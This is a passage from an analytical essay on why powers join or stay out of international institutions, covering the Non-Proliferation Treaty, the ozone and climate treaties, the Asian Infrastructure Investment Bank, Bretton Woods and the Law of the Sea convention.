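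On 12 June 1968 the French delegate, Armand Bérard, told the United Nations General Assembly that France would not join the nuclear treaty but would behave like the states that did. Cabanel (1992), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*, explained to the French Senate that France thought the urgent task was to eliminate nuclear weapons, whereas the treaty endorsed the monopoly of the states that had them. France also complained that it had not taken part in the talks in Geneva, though it had chosen to leave its seat there empty. The Los Angeles Times' *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact* (1991) reports that French leaders also believed their country's survival depended on an independent nuclear force to counterbalance the two superpowers.

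China objected more fiercely. Its premier, Zhou Enlai, said in 1961 that nuclear war would become less likely if every country had nuclear weapons. In June 1968 the *People's Daily* called the treaty "a big nuclear collusion of the United States and the Soviet Union". *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002) argues that China's main motive was to develop its own weapons without constraints, and that ideology was secondary.

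Once China had the bomb, its actions became more cautious than its rhetoric. In 1965 the foreign minister, Chen Yi, said it was unrealistic to ask China to help others make atomic bombs, and China reportedly turned down requests from Egypt and Libya. By the early 1970s its leaders were worried that Japan would build nuclear weapons. But they still held that the growing superpower arsenals made other countries want the bomb, so the superpowers had to disarm first.

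### Why membership cost them little

By the late 1980s, France and China were already doing most of what the Non-Proliferation Treaty would require. In 1976, after its planned nuclear sales to South Africa and Pakistan drew attention abroad, France set up a council under its president to supervise nuclear exports. Two years later it adopted the main supplier countries' export guidelines. China joined the IAEA in 1984 and promised to place its nuclear exports under inspection. Chinese officials told Medeiros in interviews that in the mid-1980s they had noticed the irony of opposing the treaty on ideological grounds when membership would be "cost-free".

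The French government made a similar point in public. In *Projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité sur la non-prolifération des armes* (1992), his request for parliamentary approval, Foreign Minister Dumas assured legislators that joining would bring no additional constraints or inspections. France could also go on testing its weapons. Cabanel called the decision to join "essentially political".

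France did accept one new restriction at about the same time. It had been willing to sell nuclear equipment to countries that allowed inspection of the purchase, even if they kept their other plants closed to inspectors. In September 1991 it adopted the stricter rule that the United States favoured and limited new sales to countries that opened all their plants. That ruled out new contracts with India, Pakistan, Israel, Algeria and Cuba. A British diplomatic record of 8 May 1991, summarised in Nonproarchive's *Pages 135-146 from FCO 177-95* (2023), describes France as ready for this change but troubled by its existing arrangements with India and Pakistan. The stricter rule went beyond what France and many other suppliers thought the treaty required, so the restriction resulted more from the new policy than from treaty membership.

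### What changed in 1991

The reserved place had been available since 1968, so it cannot explain why France and China waited until the 1990s.

The end of the Cold War removed part of France's and China's arguments for staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France's nuclear force had less purpose once the two superpowers became less hostile to each other. Chinese officials told Medeiros that American and Soviet arms reductions had weakened China's objection of principle, and that this mattered especially to the Chinese armed forces. The two superpowers signed a treaty reducing their long-range nuclear forces on 31 July 1991, ten days before China announced its decision to join. But each would keep thousands of warheads while China had a few hundred, so China could have kept using its old argument if it had wanted to stay out.

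Both countries were also becoming isolated. Every other member of the European Community had joined the treaty by 1987, and the Community was now planning a common foreign policy. According to the British record, French officials were concerned about being alone and were considering either joining at once or postponing the decision until 1994, which would still have left time to join before the treaty's members voted in 1995 on whether to extend it. Dumas cited the common European policy as one reason for joining. President François Mitterrand announced the decision on 3 June 1991.

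China's isolation was more serious. After the army killed pro-democracy demonstrators around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, Western governments and Japan cut back their contacts and aid. Developing countries, including Egypt, Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, had also been joining the treaty, even though China claimed to speak for them and objected that the treaty discriminated against them.

Premier Li Peng told Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, in Beijing on 10 August 1991 that China would sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kaifu was the first leader of a major industrial democracy to visit since the Tiananmen killings. Medeiros notes that Japan had been providing about 70 per cent of China's development aid and had suspended much of it. During the visit, the two governments discussed $6 billion in assistance for Chinese projects. *Japan-China Summit Meeting (Arms Control and Disarmament)*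 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 1991) records that Li asked Kaifu to urge other nuclear powers to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but said this was not a condition. *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty* (Los Angeles Times) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman also said China would attach no conditions to its signature.

France's announcement had left China as the only declared nuclear power outside the treaty. Medeiros thinks this affected only the timing of China's decision. Chinese officials had been discussing membership since about 1987, and in August 1990 they sent observers to the treaty's review conference, as France did. Medeiros is probably right, although he interviewed the officials about ten years later, and they had some reason to present the choice as China's own.

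The Gulf War of early 1991 probably influenced the French decision. French leaders knew that their troops had faced weapons France had sold to Iraq. But the most alarming discoveries in Iraq came too late to cause the decision, as inspectors found the main equipment of Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme in late June, about three weeks after Mitterrand's announcement. China announced its decision after the discoveries, but Medeiros's Chinese sources emphasised the dangers of a nuclear Japan or Taiwan and of the spread of weapons technology. Iraq's programme was also an awkward argument for joining the treaty, since Iraq had been a member all along.

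### How much the privileged status mattered

India, Pakistan and Israel also saw the Cold War end and Iraq's nuclear programme exposed, and they faced pressure to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But joining would have required them to give up nuclear weapons, and they stayed out. South Africa gave up its six finished weapons to join in July 1991. Of the holdouts determined to keep nuclear arms, only France and China joined, and the treaty recognised both as nuclear-weapon states. The end of the Cold War and the risk of isolation seem to explain when France and China joined, but these pressures were enough only because they had so little to give up.

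The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sponsored the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China had once denounced the first two as conspirators. But China did not have to trust them very much to join, because the treaty has no executive board that could overrule it and inspectors had no right to visit Chinese plants. Sha Zukang, a Chinese disarmament ambassador, recalled in an interview published by the Wilson Center (2016) that China still issued a statement of reservations when it joined.

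China acceded to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 9 March 1992 and France on 3 August, according to the US Department of State's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992).

After joining the nuclear treaty, China was slow to change its exports. In 1996 the United States challenged it over the sale to Pakistan of ring magnets, which are parts for machines that enrich uranium. China then promised not to assist any nuclear plant closed to inspectors. It continued to supply Iran, arguing correctly that the treaty allowed civilian trade with a member whose plants were under inspection.

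### The ozone treaty's penalties and payments

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Industrial countries promised to halve their CFC use by 1998. Developing countries could wait ten years before cutting theirs, as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person each year.

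China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol. They argued that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage to the ozone layer and that a few Western companies controlled the substitutes for CFCs. Both also wanted many more of their citizens to own refrigerators, and joining would have meant paying more for them and depending on foreign companies for the technology.

China and India's future consumption mattered far more than their current use, which was only a few per cent of the world total. At the treaty's limit of 0.3 kilograms per person, China's 1.1 billion people and India's 850 million could together have used about 585,000 tonnes a year. If industrial countries accounted for 85 per cent of the roughly 1.1 million tonnes the world used in 1986, halving their use would save about 470,000 tonnes, so growth in China and India could have cancelled the entire saving. Outside the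 treaty, even that limit would not have applied to them.

The Protocol also restricted trade with non-members, so a country could not avoid the controls and keep its export markets by refusing to sign. From 1990 members could not buy CFCs from non-members. An amendment agreed that year banned sales to non-members from 1993, and a further rule blocked imports from them of refrigerators, air conditioners and other products that contained the gases. A non-member was exempt from these limits if it proved that it followed the treaty's controls.

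These rules would have hurt a small importer quickly, but China and India made CFCs themselves and could have supplied their own markets for some time. Their larger problem was that industrial countries agreed in London in June 1990 to stop using CFCs by 2000. New CFC factories would then be using a technology that the richest markets had abandoned.

At the same meeting, the members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. For example, if a refrigerator factory would cost $10 million with CFCs and $12 million with a safer substitute, the fund could cover the $2 million difference. It would start with $160 million for 1991 to 1993. Members would add up to $80 million if more countries joined, and negotiators understood this to mean $40 million each for China and India. Donors and recipients would have seven seats each on the fund's executive committee, and a disputed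 decision would need a majority of each group.

The American government opposed a new fund until shortly before the meeting. It agreed after negotiators added a statement that the arrangement would not set a precedent for other environmental problems. American officials were thinking of climate change, which could cost them much more.

China joined the ozone treaty on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. The $40 million set aside for India was less than five cents per Indian, so it cannot have covered the cost of giving up CFCs. The principle that donors would keep paying probably mattered more. In 1999 the treaty's fund agreed to give China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC production. China stopped most of its production in 2007, ahead of the 2010 deadline, although scientists later traced new illegal emissions of one CFC largely to eastern China.

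The fund seems to have been decisive for both countries. They had asked for financial help, stayed out after the first trade limits took effect, and joined once the other members had promised to pay. But the trade limits probably reduced the amount they could demand. For example, if joining costs a country 100 and staying out costs it nothing, it will demand at least 100 to join. If trade limits make staying out cost 70, it should accept a little over 30.

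South Korea's entry suggests that trade limits could be enough to get some countries to join. It used too much CFC per person to qualify for help from the fund at first, but its companies exported cars and appliances, and it joined in February 1992.

### Why the United States refused Kyoto

The United States opposed mandatory emission cuts that did not apply to its competitors. On 25 July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel's resolution against signing any climate treaty that required industrial countries to cut emissions unless developing countries accepted specific commitments in the same period. The senators also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy.

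The Kyoto Protocol, which negotiators completed that December, did not meet the Senate's first condition because it set a target for the United States but none for China or India. It required the United States to cut its average emissions in 2008–2012 to 7 per cent below their 1990 level. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the Protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote to four senators that he opposed it because it "exempts 80 percent of the world" and would damage the economy.

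The other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol. It could take effect only if the countries that ratified it included industrial countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for 36 per cent and Russia for 17, so without the Americans, Russia could block the treaty. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would speed up its ratification of Kyoto. The treaty took effect in February 2005.

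The American government felt little pressure to follow other countries into the Kyoto Protocol. Unlike the ozone treaty, the protocol did not restrict trade with non-members, so American companies could keep selling to its members without cutting emissions. They also benefited from whatever the members did to slow global warming.

### China at Copenhagen

By 2009 China was the world's largest emitter, and the Copenhagen climate conference that December could achieve little without it. China offered to reduce the carbon dioxide it emitted per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020. This target constrained wasteful growth but allowed total emissions to rise. An economy that triples in size while cutting its emissions per unit of output by 45 per cent still emits 65 per cent more.

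Chinese negotiators refused to make this offer an international obligation and resisted outside checks. European participants also blamed them for removing long-term goals from the text, including one for rich countries to cut their emissions by 80 per cent by 2050.

China opposed other countries' targets because a global goal combined with a goal for rich countries would have set a limit on developing countries that nobody had openly negotiated. For example, if rich countries emit 45 units and the rest of the world 55, halving the total leaves 50. If rich countries then cut their emissions by 80 per cent, they keep 9 units, which leaves 41 for everyone else, a cut of about a quarter.

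On the last evening, President Barack Obama joined a meeting of the Chinese, Indian, Brazilian and South African leaders, and they agreed on a short accord. Countries would list their own pledges. Developing countries would report on their actions and accept "international consultations and analysis", provided the process respected their sovereignty. Several other governments objected, so the conference took note of the accord rather than adopting it. Yet the Paris Agreement later used the same method of national pledges.

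### How self-chosen targets met both objections

At a 2011 conference in Durban, governments decided to negotiate a new climate agreement that would apply to all countries. Two years later, in Warsaw, they invited every country to prepare its own contribution before the Paris conference. More than 180 countries had done so by the time that conference opened in late 2015.

| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
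|---|---|---|
| Countries with emission targets | Industrial countries | All members |
| Who chooses the targets | Negotiators | Each government |
| Legal duty to meet them | Yes | No |
| Other legal duties | Reporting, with reviews and penalties | Submit a new target every five years, take domestic measures and report |

This design addressed the American complaint that China and India had no commitments. It also addressed China's objection to a limit imposed by other countries, since China would choose its own target and could let its emissions keep rising for some years. The agreement requires its system for checking progress to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive". But American negotiators got a common reporting system, which China had earlier resisted, with flexibility for developing countries that needed it.

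Self-chosen targets also allowed Obama to avoid a Senate vote he would have lost. When the Senate approved the UN climate convention in 1992, its foreign relations committee said that any later agreement with legally binding targets would have to come back to the Senate. The Paris Agreement requires governments to submit targets but not to meet them, so the Obama administration argued that the president could accept the agreement under the 1992 convention and existing American law. Republican critics replied that it was a treaty in all but name.

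On the final afternoon of the Paris climate talks, American lawyers noticed that the text said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets, where they had expected "should". They believed "shall" would create a legal duty and require Senate approval. The conference secretariat corrected the word as a technical error, and the delegates adopted the agreement on 12 December 2015.

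Paris met the senators' 1997 demands only in part. They had asked for commitments from developing countries on a fixed schedule, but Paris made emissions targets voluntary for every country. There is no sign that two-thirds of the Senate would have approved it. Obama could promise cuts even though a climate bill had failed in the Senate in 2010, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate greenhouse gases under existing law. Acceptance depended on the president alone, so another president could reverse it, and the United States has since left the agreement twice.

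### From a two-party deal to a universal agreement

On 12 November 2014, after months of private talks, Obama and President Xi Jinping jointly announced their countries' planned targets in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, or earlier if possible, and to get about a fifth of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030.

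The announcement mattered partly because the two countries produced more than two-fifths of the world's carbon dioxide. It also let each government tell its critics at home that the other was acting. Until then, American politicians had used China's lack of commitments as a reason to do nothing, while Chinese officials had pointed to the American record. Other countries also lost an excuse for delay, because the two largest emitters had published their plans more than a year before the deadline.

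The announcement also helped with the wording of the agreement. The 1992 convention contained the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities", which developing countries had relied on to resist commitments of their own. Obama and Xi kept the phrase but added "in light of different national circumstances". This allowed a country's duties to change as it grew richer, without abolishing the distinction between developed and developing countries. Governments used the longer phrase at a conference in Lima a month later, and then in the Paris Agreement.

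The 2014 announcement by the United States and China created no legal obligations. It fitted into negotiations that were already under way and did not replace a wider framework, as the missile treaties had. Obama and Xi brought their countries into the Paris Agreement together on 3 September 2016. To take effect, the agreement needed at least 55 members that together produced at least 55 per cent of global emissions. By the United Nations' count, the United States and China accounted for 38 per cent. The agreement took effect two months after they joined.

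Before Obama and Xi announced their deal, governments had already agreed at Durban to include every country and at Warsaw to let each choose its own contribution. The deal deserves only part of the credit, for making this approach more likely to succeed.

### Three explanations of China's conduct

Kastner, Pearson and Rector's theory is based on outside options and indispensability. They class China's nuclear policy mostly as acceptance and its climate policy as a move from hold-up to investment.

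Their account of the nuclear case fits how China joined. The treaty had worked without China for more than twenty years, so Beijing could not expect to be offered new terms, and Li did not ask for any as a condition of joining. But "acceptance" covers both a government that benefits from a treaty while denouncing it and one that becomes a member. China moved from the first position to the second in 1992, and the theory does not explain that change unless we assume that diplomatic isolation made China's outside option worse. That seems reasonable, although isolation is harder to measure than trade or currency reserves.

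Kastner and colleagues say that their approach adds to theories of socialisation, such as Johnston's. Medeiros gives learning a larger role. He describes a growing community of Chinese arms control specialists, some of whom changed their view of the treaty before the leadership did. In 1990 Colonel Zou Yunhua wrote that, despite its defects, the treaty had contributed to international peace and security. But Medeiros also reports that China's immediate motive for joining was to escape isolation after Tiananmen. Learning may have made joining a respectable option, which leaders took when they needed better relations abroad. Medeiros also stresses American pressure and incentives. China's nuclear industry wanted American reactors, and the United States had made joining the treaty a condition for putting a 1985 trade agreement into effect.

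The move from hold-up to investment describes the difference between the Copenhagen and Paris climate conferences well. China was indispensable at both, so the theory implies that China's outside options got worse in between. One possible reason is that Chinese leaders had come to expect more harm from a warmer climate. China also had growing solar and wind industries, which would sell more if other countries cut their emissions.

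Another explanation is that China changed its policy mainly because of air pollution at home. In January 2013 smog covered Beijing and much of northern China. Hourly readings of fine particles in the capital peaked at more than thirty times the World Health Organization's recommended daily level. That September the government announced limits on coal in the most polluted regions, and in March 2014 Premier Li Keqiang declared war on pollution. Cutting coal to clean the air also reduces carbon dioxide emissions, so a climate target would have cost China less than it had in 2009.

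Air pollution could explain the content and timing of China's 2014 target, but not why its position began to change. China had accepted the plan for a universal agreement at Durban in December 2011, more than a year before the worst smog. Officials could also have cleaned the air without an international agreement or lower carbon emissions, by filtering the smoke, moving power stations away from cities, or turning coal into gas in remote provinces, which produces more carbon dioxide than burning it directly. The smog probably made a more ambitious target easier to accept, while diplomacy explains why China announced it jointly with the United States.

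The evidence that Chinese climate officials changed their minds is weaker. Xie Zhenhua was a senior negotiator at both Copenhagen and Paris, so China did not need new negotiators to change its position. But the country's top leadership changed in 2012 and 2013. Xie may have come to see the problem differently, or he may have received different instructions. To tell which, we would need to know what he advised his superiors before their policy changed.

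## Has a leading power joined an economic institution led by its rival?

No single country ran the ozone and climate treaties, so governments could join them without accepting a rival's leadership. In 2013 China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a development bank headquartered in Beijing. Most of America's allies joined, but the United States stayed out. The AIIB is the closest precedent for how a leading power responds to a rival's institution. China has since founded other institutions, including the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2026.

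### China's proposal and the American objections

A development bank borrows cheaply, backed by its members' capital, and lends the money for roads, power stations and similar projects. President Xi Jinping proposed a new one while visiting Indonesia in October 2013. Snell (2015), in *U.S. Allies Split with Washington, Bank with China*, reports that China pointed to a shortage of money for infrastructure. The Manila-based Asian Development Bank, in which Japan has the leading role, had estimated in 2009 that Asia would need $8 trillion of infrastructure over a decade. It expected to lend only about $13 billion a year itself.

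China also wanted more influence than the existing banks gave it. It had about 6.5 per cent of the votes in the Asian Development Bank, while Japan and the United States each had more than 15 per cent. In 2010 the members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, agreed to increase China's voting share, but the US Congress did not approve the change until 2015. Jacob Lew, the American treasury secretary, admitted that emerging economies were looking elsewhere because the United States had "stalled a very mild and reasonable set of reforms".

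American officials doubted that the new bank would protect the environment, workers and local people. China's earlier loans to African governments had carried few such protections, and some of the money had ended up in leaders' private accounts. The officials also feared the bank would undercut the World Bank, where the United States can veto major decisions.

The United States urged its allies not to become founding members of the AIIB. According to Euro2day's *Obama says AIIB could be positive for Asia*, American officials argued that allies would have more influence over the bank's standards if they stayed outside and lobbied China as a group. The argument was reasonable, since governments that had not yet joined could still withhold their money and endorsement. But the strategy would work only if all the allies stayed out, and China had set a deadline of 31 March 2015 for founding members.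 Governments that applied by then could help draft the bank's articles, so an ally that followed the American advice risked missing that chance while others joined.

### Britain breaks ranks

Twenty-one Asian countries signed a memorandum in October 2014 to found the bank, but in early 2015 China and India were still the only major economies among them. Britain applied on 12 March. George Osborne, its finance minister, said that membership would help British companies invest in the world's fastest-growing markets, and that Britain would help give the bank high standards.

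Britain did not tell President Barack Obama in advance that it would apply to join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, according to The Washington Times (2015). An American official complained of "a trend toward constant accommodation of China", according to Dawn's *US attacks UK over China stance*. France, Germany and Italy applied five days after Britain, and Australia and South Korea soon followed. The bank had 57 founding members. By January 2023, the United States, Japan and Mexico were the only members of the G20 group of large economies outside it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2023), a briefing for American legislators.

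The allies had less to lose than the United States. Neither Britain nor Germany could veto World Bank decisions alone, so they had no comparable power for a competing bank to threaten. China was also a distant trading partner for them rather than a military rival.

### Softer language, joint loans and no membership

On 28 April 2015 Obama said it was "simply not true" that his administration had opposed the AIIB or lobbied against it, and that the bank "could be a positive thing" if it was well run (Mason, 2015, *Obama says not opposed to China-led AIIB but cites governance concerns*). After Xi visited the White House that September, an official fact sheet welcomed China's growing contributions to infrastructure finance. The Diplomat's *Have the US and China Come to an Understanding on the AIIB?* (2015) took this as a sign that the two governments had reached a working understanding. TXF's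 *US* (2016) reported that in May 2016 Nathan Sheets, a senior Treasury official, called the bank a possible "constructive addition" but said the United States had no plans to invest in it.

The World Bank meanwhile agreed to lend alongside the AIIB. In one early project, both banks helped finance an $824 million extension of the Tarbela hydroelectric dam in Pakistan, for which the AIIB lent $300 million. The Congressional Research Service's 2017 study *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB)* explains that such joint projects must follow the partner lender's environmental and social rules. The United States is the World Bank's largest shareholder, so it has some influence over their joint projects without belonging to the AIIB.

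By January 2026 the two banks had 56 joint projects and the AIIB had 111 approved members, according to the AIIB's fact sheet (AIIB (2026)). The AIIB approved $10.6 billion for 57 projects in 2025, according to its report on that year's bonds (AIIB (2026)). Xinhua's *AIIB annual meeting eyes greater development impact, innovation* (2026) reports that the AIIB had approved a total of more than $79 billion for over 400 projects by September.

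The United States was still not a member of the AIIB in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) lists more than a dozen options for Congress on China's role in development lending, and joining the AIIB is not one of them. The closest option is to request an analysis of joint lending with the AIIB. American cooperation through the World Bank falls short of acceptance, because the United States has made no commitments to the AIIB and could oppose the next joint loan.

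### Did outside pressure change the bank's standards?

Lew told Congress in March 2016 that the United States had pressed China and the other participants to adopt high standards, with "a lot of success". The bank had just approved a set of environmental and social rules. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, found that the bank's commitments on openness and public participation went further than those of China's development banks. Critics complained that the rules did not exclude coal and relied heavily on borrowers' own procedures.

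Lew had an interest in claiming credit. Jin Liqun, who was setting up the bank and became its first president, had already promised in 2014 to follow international standards and tolerate no corruption. That was before any large Western country had applied, so the Europeans cannot have caused the promise, though American criticism may have. China also had its own reasons to run the bank carefully, because it was the first development bank China had led and China could use its state banks for projects that would not meet the new rules.

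The timing is better evidence that wider membership changed how China presented the bank. In November 2014 Xi said its purpose was to finance infrastructure in the countries of "One Belt, One Road", his programme of transport and trade links across Asia and beyond. In mid-2015, after the Europeans had applied, Chinese officials began to distance the bank from the programme, and in 2016 Jin said the bank would also lend to countries outside it. Yet many of the bank's first projects were along the programme's routes.

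The bank's early lending is weak evidence of how strict it would be by itself, because it financed six of its first nine projects with older institutions, whose rules applied to those projects. According to January 2026 figures, that share has since fallen to a little over a third, so the bank's own rules now govern most of its projects. Zhu (2026), in *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in a Fracturing Multilateral System*, reports that the bank's complaints office had registered no complaints from people affected by a project. This could mean the projects do little harm, but campaigners think it means the complaints process does not work.

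Outside pressure therefore probably helped shape the written standards, but we can't tell how much from this evidence. We would need drafts from before and after the Western countries joined, and records of who asked for each change.

### China's veto

According to a newspaper report that Snell cites, talks with the Europeans reached a turning point when China indicated that it would not seek a veto. The Chinese foreign ministry denied making such an offer. Zhu writes that Chinese negotiators reduced their country's voting share to calm fears of Chinese control, but kept enough votes to block major decisions. Ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes cast, but electing the president or increasing the capital takes 75 per cent of all votes. Global Trade Review reported that China had 26.06 per cent when the founders signed.

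In 2017 Jin suggested that China might be willing to lose its veto as more countries joined, according to The Diplomat's *China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank Set For Membership Expansion* (2017). Membership has almost doubled since the founding, but China still has 26.4 per cent of the votes. Most new members have small economies and took few shares.

A large American share would have ended China's veto, unless China bought more shares too. If China has 26.4 votes out of 100, its share falls to 25 per cent once other countries add 5.6 votes, so a new member would need slightly more than 5.3 per cent of the enlarged total. But a share that large would probably require the bank to increase its capital, which China could block.

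The United States could not have obtained a veto of its own, though it could have blocked major decisions together with other members. The bank's articles reserve at least three-quarters of the capital for countries in Asia and Oceania unless the members agree otherwise, and the United States would have had to share the remainder with Europe, Africa and the rest of the Americas.

Western members have also not secured close supervision of the bank's management. The World Bank's directors work at its headquarters and meet at least weekly, while the AIIB's directors live elsewhere and meet much less often. The AIIB's directors still voted on every project in early 2017, but by 2026 the bank listed the president's delegated power to approve projects as one of its distinguishing features. Jin and his successor, Zou Jiayi, who took over in January 2026, are both former Chinese vice ministers of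 finance.

In 2023, the bank's Canadian communications director resigned, alleging that the Chinese Communist Party dominated it. Canada, which had joined to influence the bank from within, then suspended its participation. The bank investigated and rejected the allegation, but the suspension was still in force in June 2026. Fair Observer's *China's Grip Tightens on the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2026) argues that foreign shareholders are helping to pay for China's strategic aims. The article bases much of its case on Zou's party career, which is weaker evidence than a list of politically motivated loans would be.

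### Was it a mistake to stay out?

Robert Zoellick, a former World Bank president, called the American approach "mistaken both on policy and on execution". He thought the United States should have worked with China on the bank or proposed an alternative. Evan Feigenbaum, a former State Department official, argued that the United States should have welcomed the bank from the start, or should join now to shape its rules. The economist Joseph Stiglitz criticised American officials for objecting to a bank that would help meet a real need (Stiglitz (2015)).

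Membership would have been fairly cheap. For a 5 per cent share of the bank's $100 billion capital, the United States would have paid $1 billion in cash and promised another $4 billion in case the bank could not repay its debts. American companies might also have found it easier to win contracts.

The argument that the United States lost little by staying out rests on later events. The bank adopted rules similar to those Washington had wanted, and American allies were members who could defend them. It has not displaced the World Bank. The $10.6 billion it approved in 2025 is tiny compared with the $3 trillion a year that it says Asia needs for infrastructure. It has about 750 staff, while the World Bank has 20,000, according to Zhu.

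Obama probably could not have brought the United States into the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Congress would have had to provide the money, and it was then in its fifth year of delaying an IMF reform that the administration supported. But the administration could have stayed out without asking its allies to do the same. Its most public defeat came when they ignored that request. Japan also stayed out and suffered no comparable embarrassment. The decision not to join is easier to defend than the lobbying, which looks like a mistake.

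China's initiative may also have improved the older institutions. Congress finally approved the IMF reform two years after Xi proposed the bank, and the other development banks renewed their efforts to finance infrastructure. These changes may have had nothing to do with China's bank, but a leading power that does not want to join a rival's institution has good reason to make its own more attractive.

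### The Soviet Union and Bretton Woods

The Soviet Union had faced a similar choice seventy years earlier. In July 1944 delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to design the IMF and the World Bank. The United States would have the most votes in both institutions and would host their headquarters.

Soviet delegates bargained for better terms and got some of them. Each IMF member's quota determined its votes and how much it could borrow. The Soviet quota of $1.2 billion was the third largest, after those of the United States and Britain. The delegates also obtained a clause that let a country change its exchange rate without the IMF's consent if the change did not affect other members' international transactions. This suited the Soviet government, which controlled all of its country's foreign trade.

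Even so, the Soviet Union let the deadline of 31 December 1945 pass without ratifying. Membership would have required it to pay in gold and report its reserves and trade, which it kept secret. A planned economy also had less use for stable exchange rates than a market economy. Moscow had asked the United States for a $6 billion loan in January 1945 but had not received it, so joining offered little of the money it wanted for reconstruction. Poland and Czechoslovakia did join, but they came under firmer Soviet control, and neither was still a member of the Fund by the end of 1954.

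The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev applied to join the International Monetary Fund in July 1991, when the Soviet economy was failing. The Fund had given his government only a special association by the time the Soviet Union dissolved that December. Russia joined in June 1992. Its prices rose about twenty-five-fold that year, and its output fell by roughly 14 per cent. Western governments had promised Russia a large aid package, much of which depended on an agreement with the Fund. In August the Fund lent Russia about $1 billion.

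Russia's entry is a poor guide to what an undefeated power would do. The new government needed foreign currency that it could not raise elsewhere and wanted advice on building a market economy. President Boris Yeltsin regarded the United States as a partner, so Russia no longer saw the Fund as a rival's institution. Gorbachev's application shows that a state can seek membership before it collapses, but his government was already short of money.

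China's entry in 1980, when Beijing took over China's seats at the two institutions from the government in Taiwan, is a closer parallel in one respect, because China had not collapsed. But China was a poor country that could use the loans, and its relations with the United States, the leading shareholder, were improving. The two countries had established diplomatic relations only the year before, when both regarded the Soviet Union as the greater threat.

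### What separates the cases

| Decision | Alternative to membership | Could the institution work without it? | What allies did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and the IMF, 1945 | Planned economy with little foreign trade | Yes | Two joined and later left | Stayed out |
| China and the IMF, 1980 | Few sources of cheap foreign loans | Yes | Played little part | Joined |
| Russia and the IMF, 1992 | Almost none | Yes | Most former allies had already joined | Joined |
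| United States and the AIIB, 2015 | World Bank and Asian Development Bank | Yes | Most joined | Stayed out |

The clearest difference between these cases is what each country could do without joining. China and Russia wanted money that they could not easily get elsewhere. The United States could finance Asian infrastructure through the World Bank, where it had the most votes, and the Asian Development Bank, where it had almost as many as Japan. This fits the claim that a great power joins when exclusion would hurt it more than membership.

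Neither the IMF nor the AIIB needed the absent country to operate, so these cases don't show how a leading power would behave towards an institution that needed its membership. China could lend its own money and that of 56 other founders. If the AIIB had needed American capital to make any loans, China would have had to offer the United States much better terms or give up the project. Washington might then have won real control over the bank's rules, or been content to see the project fail.

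Allied defections affected the United States less than Gruber's theory of go-it-alone power might suggest. Britain's entry embarrassed Washington and gave the bank credibility, but it also put a friendly government inside to argue for standards the Americans wanted. A country with many allies among the members may therefore have less reason to join. The Soviet Union prevented such defections by controlling its allies, which the United States could not do.

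The leader's identity also seems to have mattered. The United States has been willing to join banks led by friendly countries. It belongs to the African Development Bank, which it did not found and where Nigeria has the most votes, and it accepts a Japanese president at the Asian Development Bank. But these are not exact tests of whether it would refuse China terms that it accepts from others, because it is one of the two largest shareholders in both banks and would have had a much smaller role in the AIIB.

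The World Bank, the American-led alternative, could also get worse. American University's *If US attempts World Bank retreat AIIB could step in* (2025) warns that China's bank could take on a bigger role if the United States weakens the World Bank. Zhu doubts that China's bank could do so easily, because it relies on the older banks as partners and cannot make the very cheap loans that the poorest countries need. The United States has remained in the World Bank, though in June 2026 it had no Senate-confirmed representative there. Even if the World Bank became much weaker, the United States would not necessarily join China's bank, because a government that let its own development bank decline would probably care less about development lending.

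## Why do concessions sometimes fail, and how long does acceptance last?

The China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank could operate without the United States, so its founders had little reason to redesign it for Washington. Negotiators of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, by contrast, rewrote the part that the United States had rejected, but the United States still has not joined. It accepted several other frameworks, including two missile treaties and the Paris Agreement, but later left them.

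### The convention and the 1994 agreement

The convention covers most of what states do at sea. A coastal state may claim a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles and control the fish and minerals within 200, while foreign ships and aircraft keep broad rights of passage. President Richard Nixon proposed such a treaty in 1970, and negotiators finished it in December 1982.

The United States objected to Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers minerals in the deep seabed beyond any country's control. A new International Seabed Authority would manage these minerals, and it could limit production and require mining companies to share their technology. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan said that these provisions were why the United States would not sign the convention. He said it would still follow the convention's rules on traditional uses of the sea, such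 as navigation and overflight.

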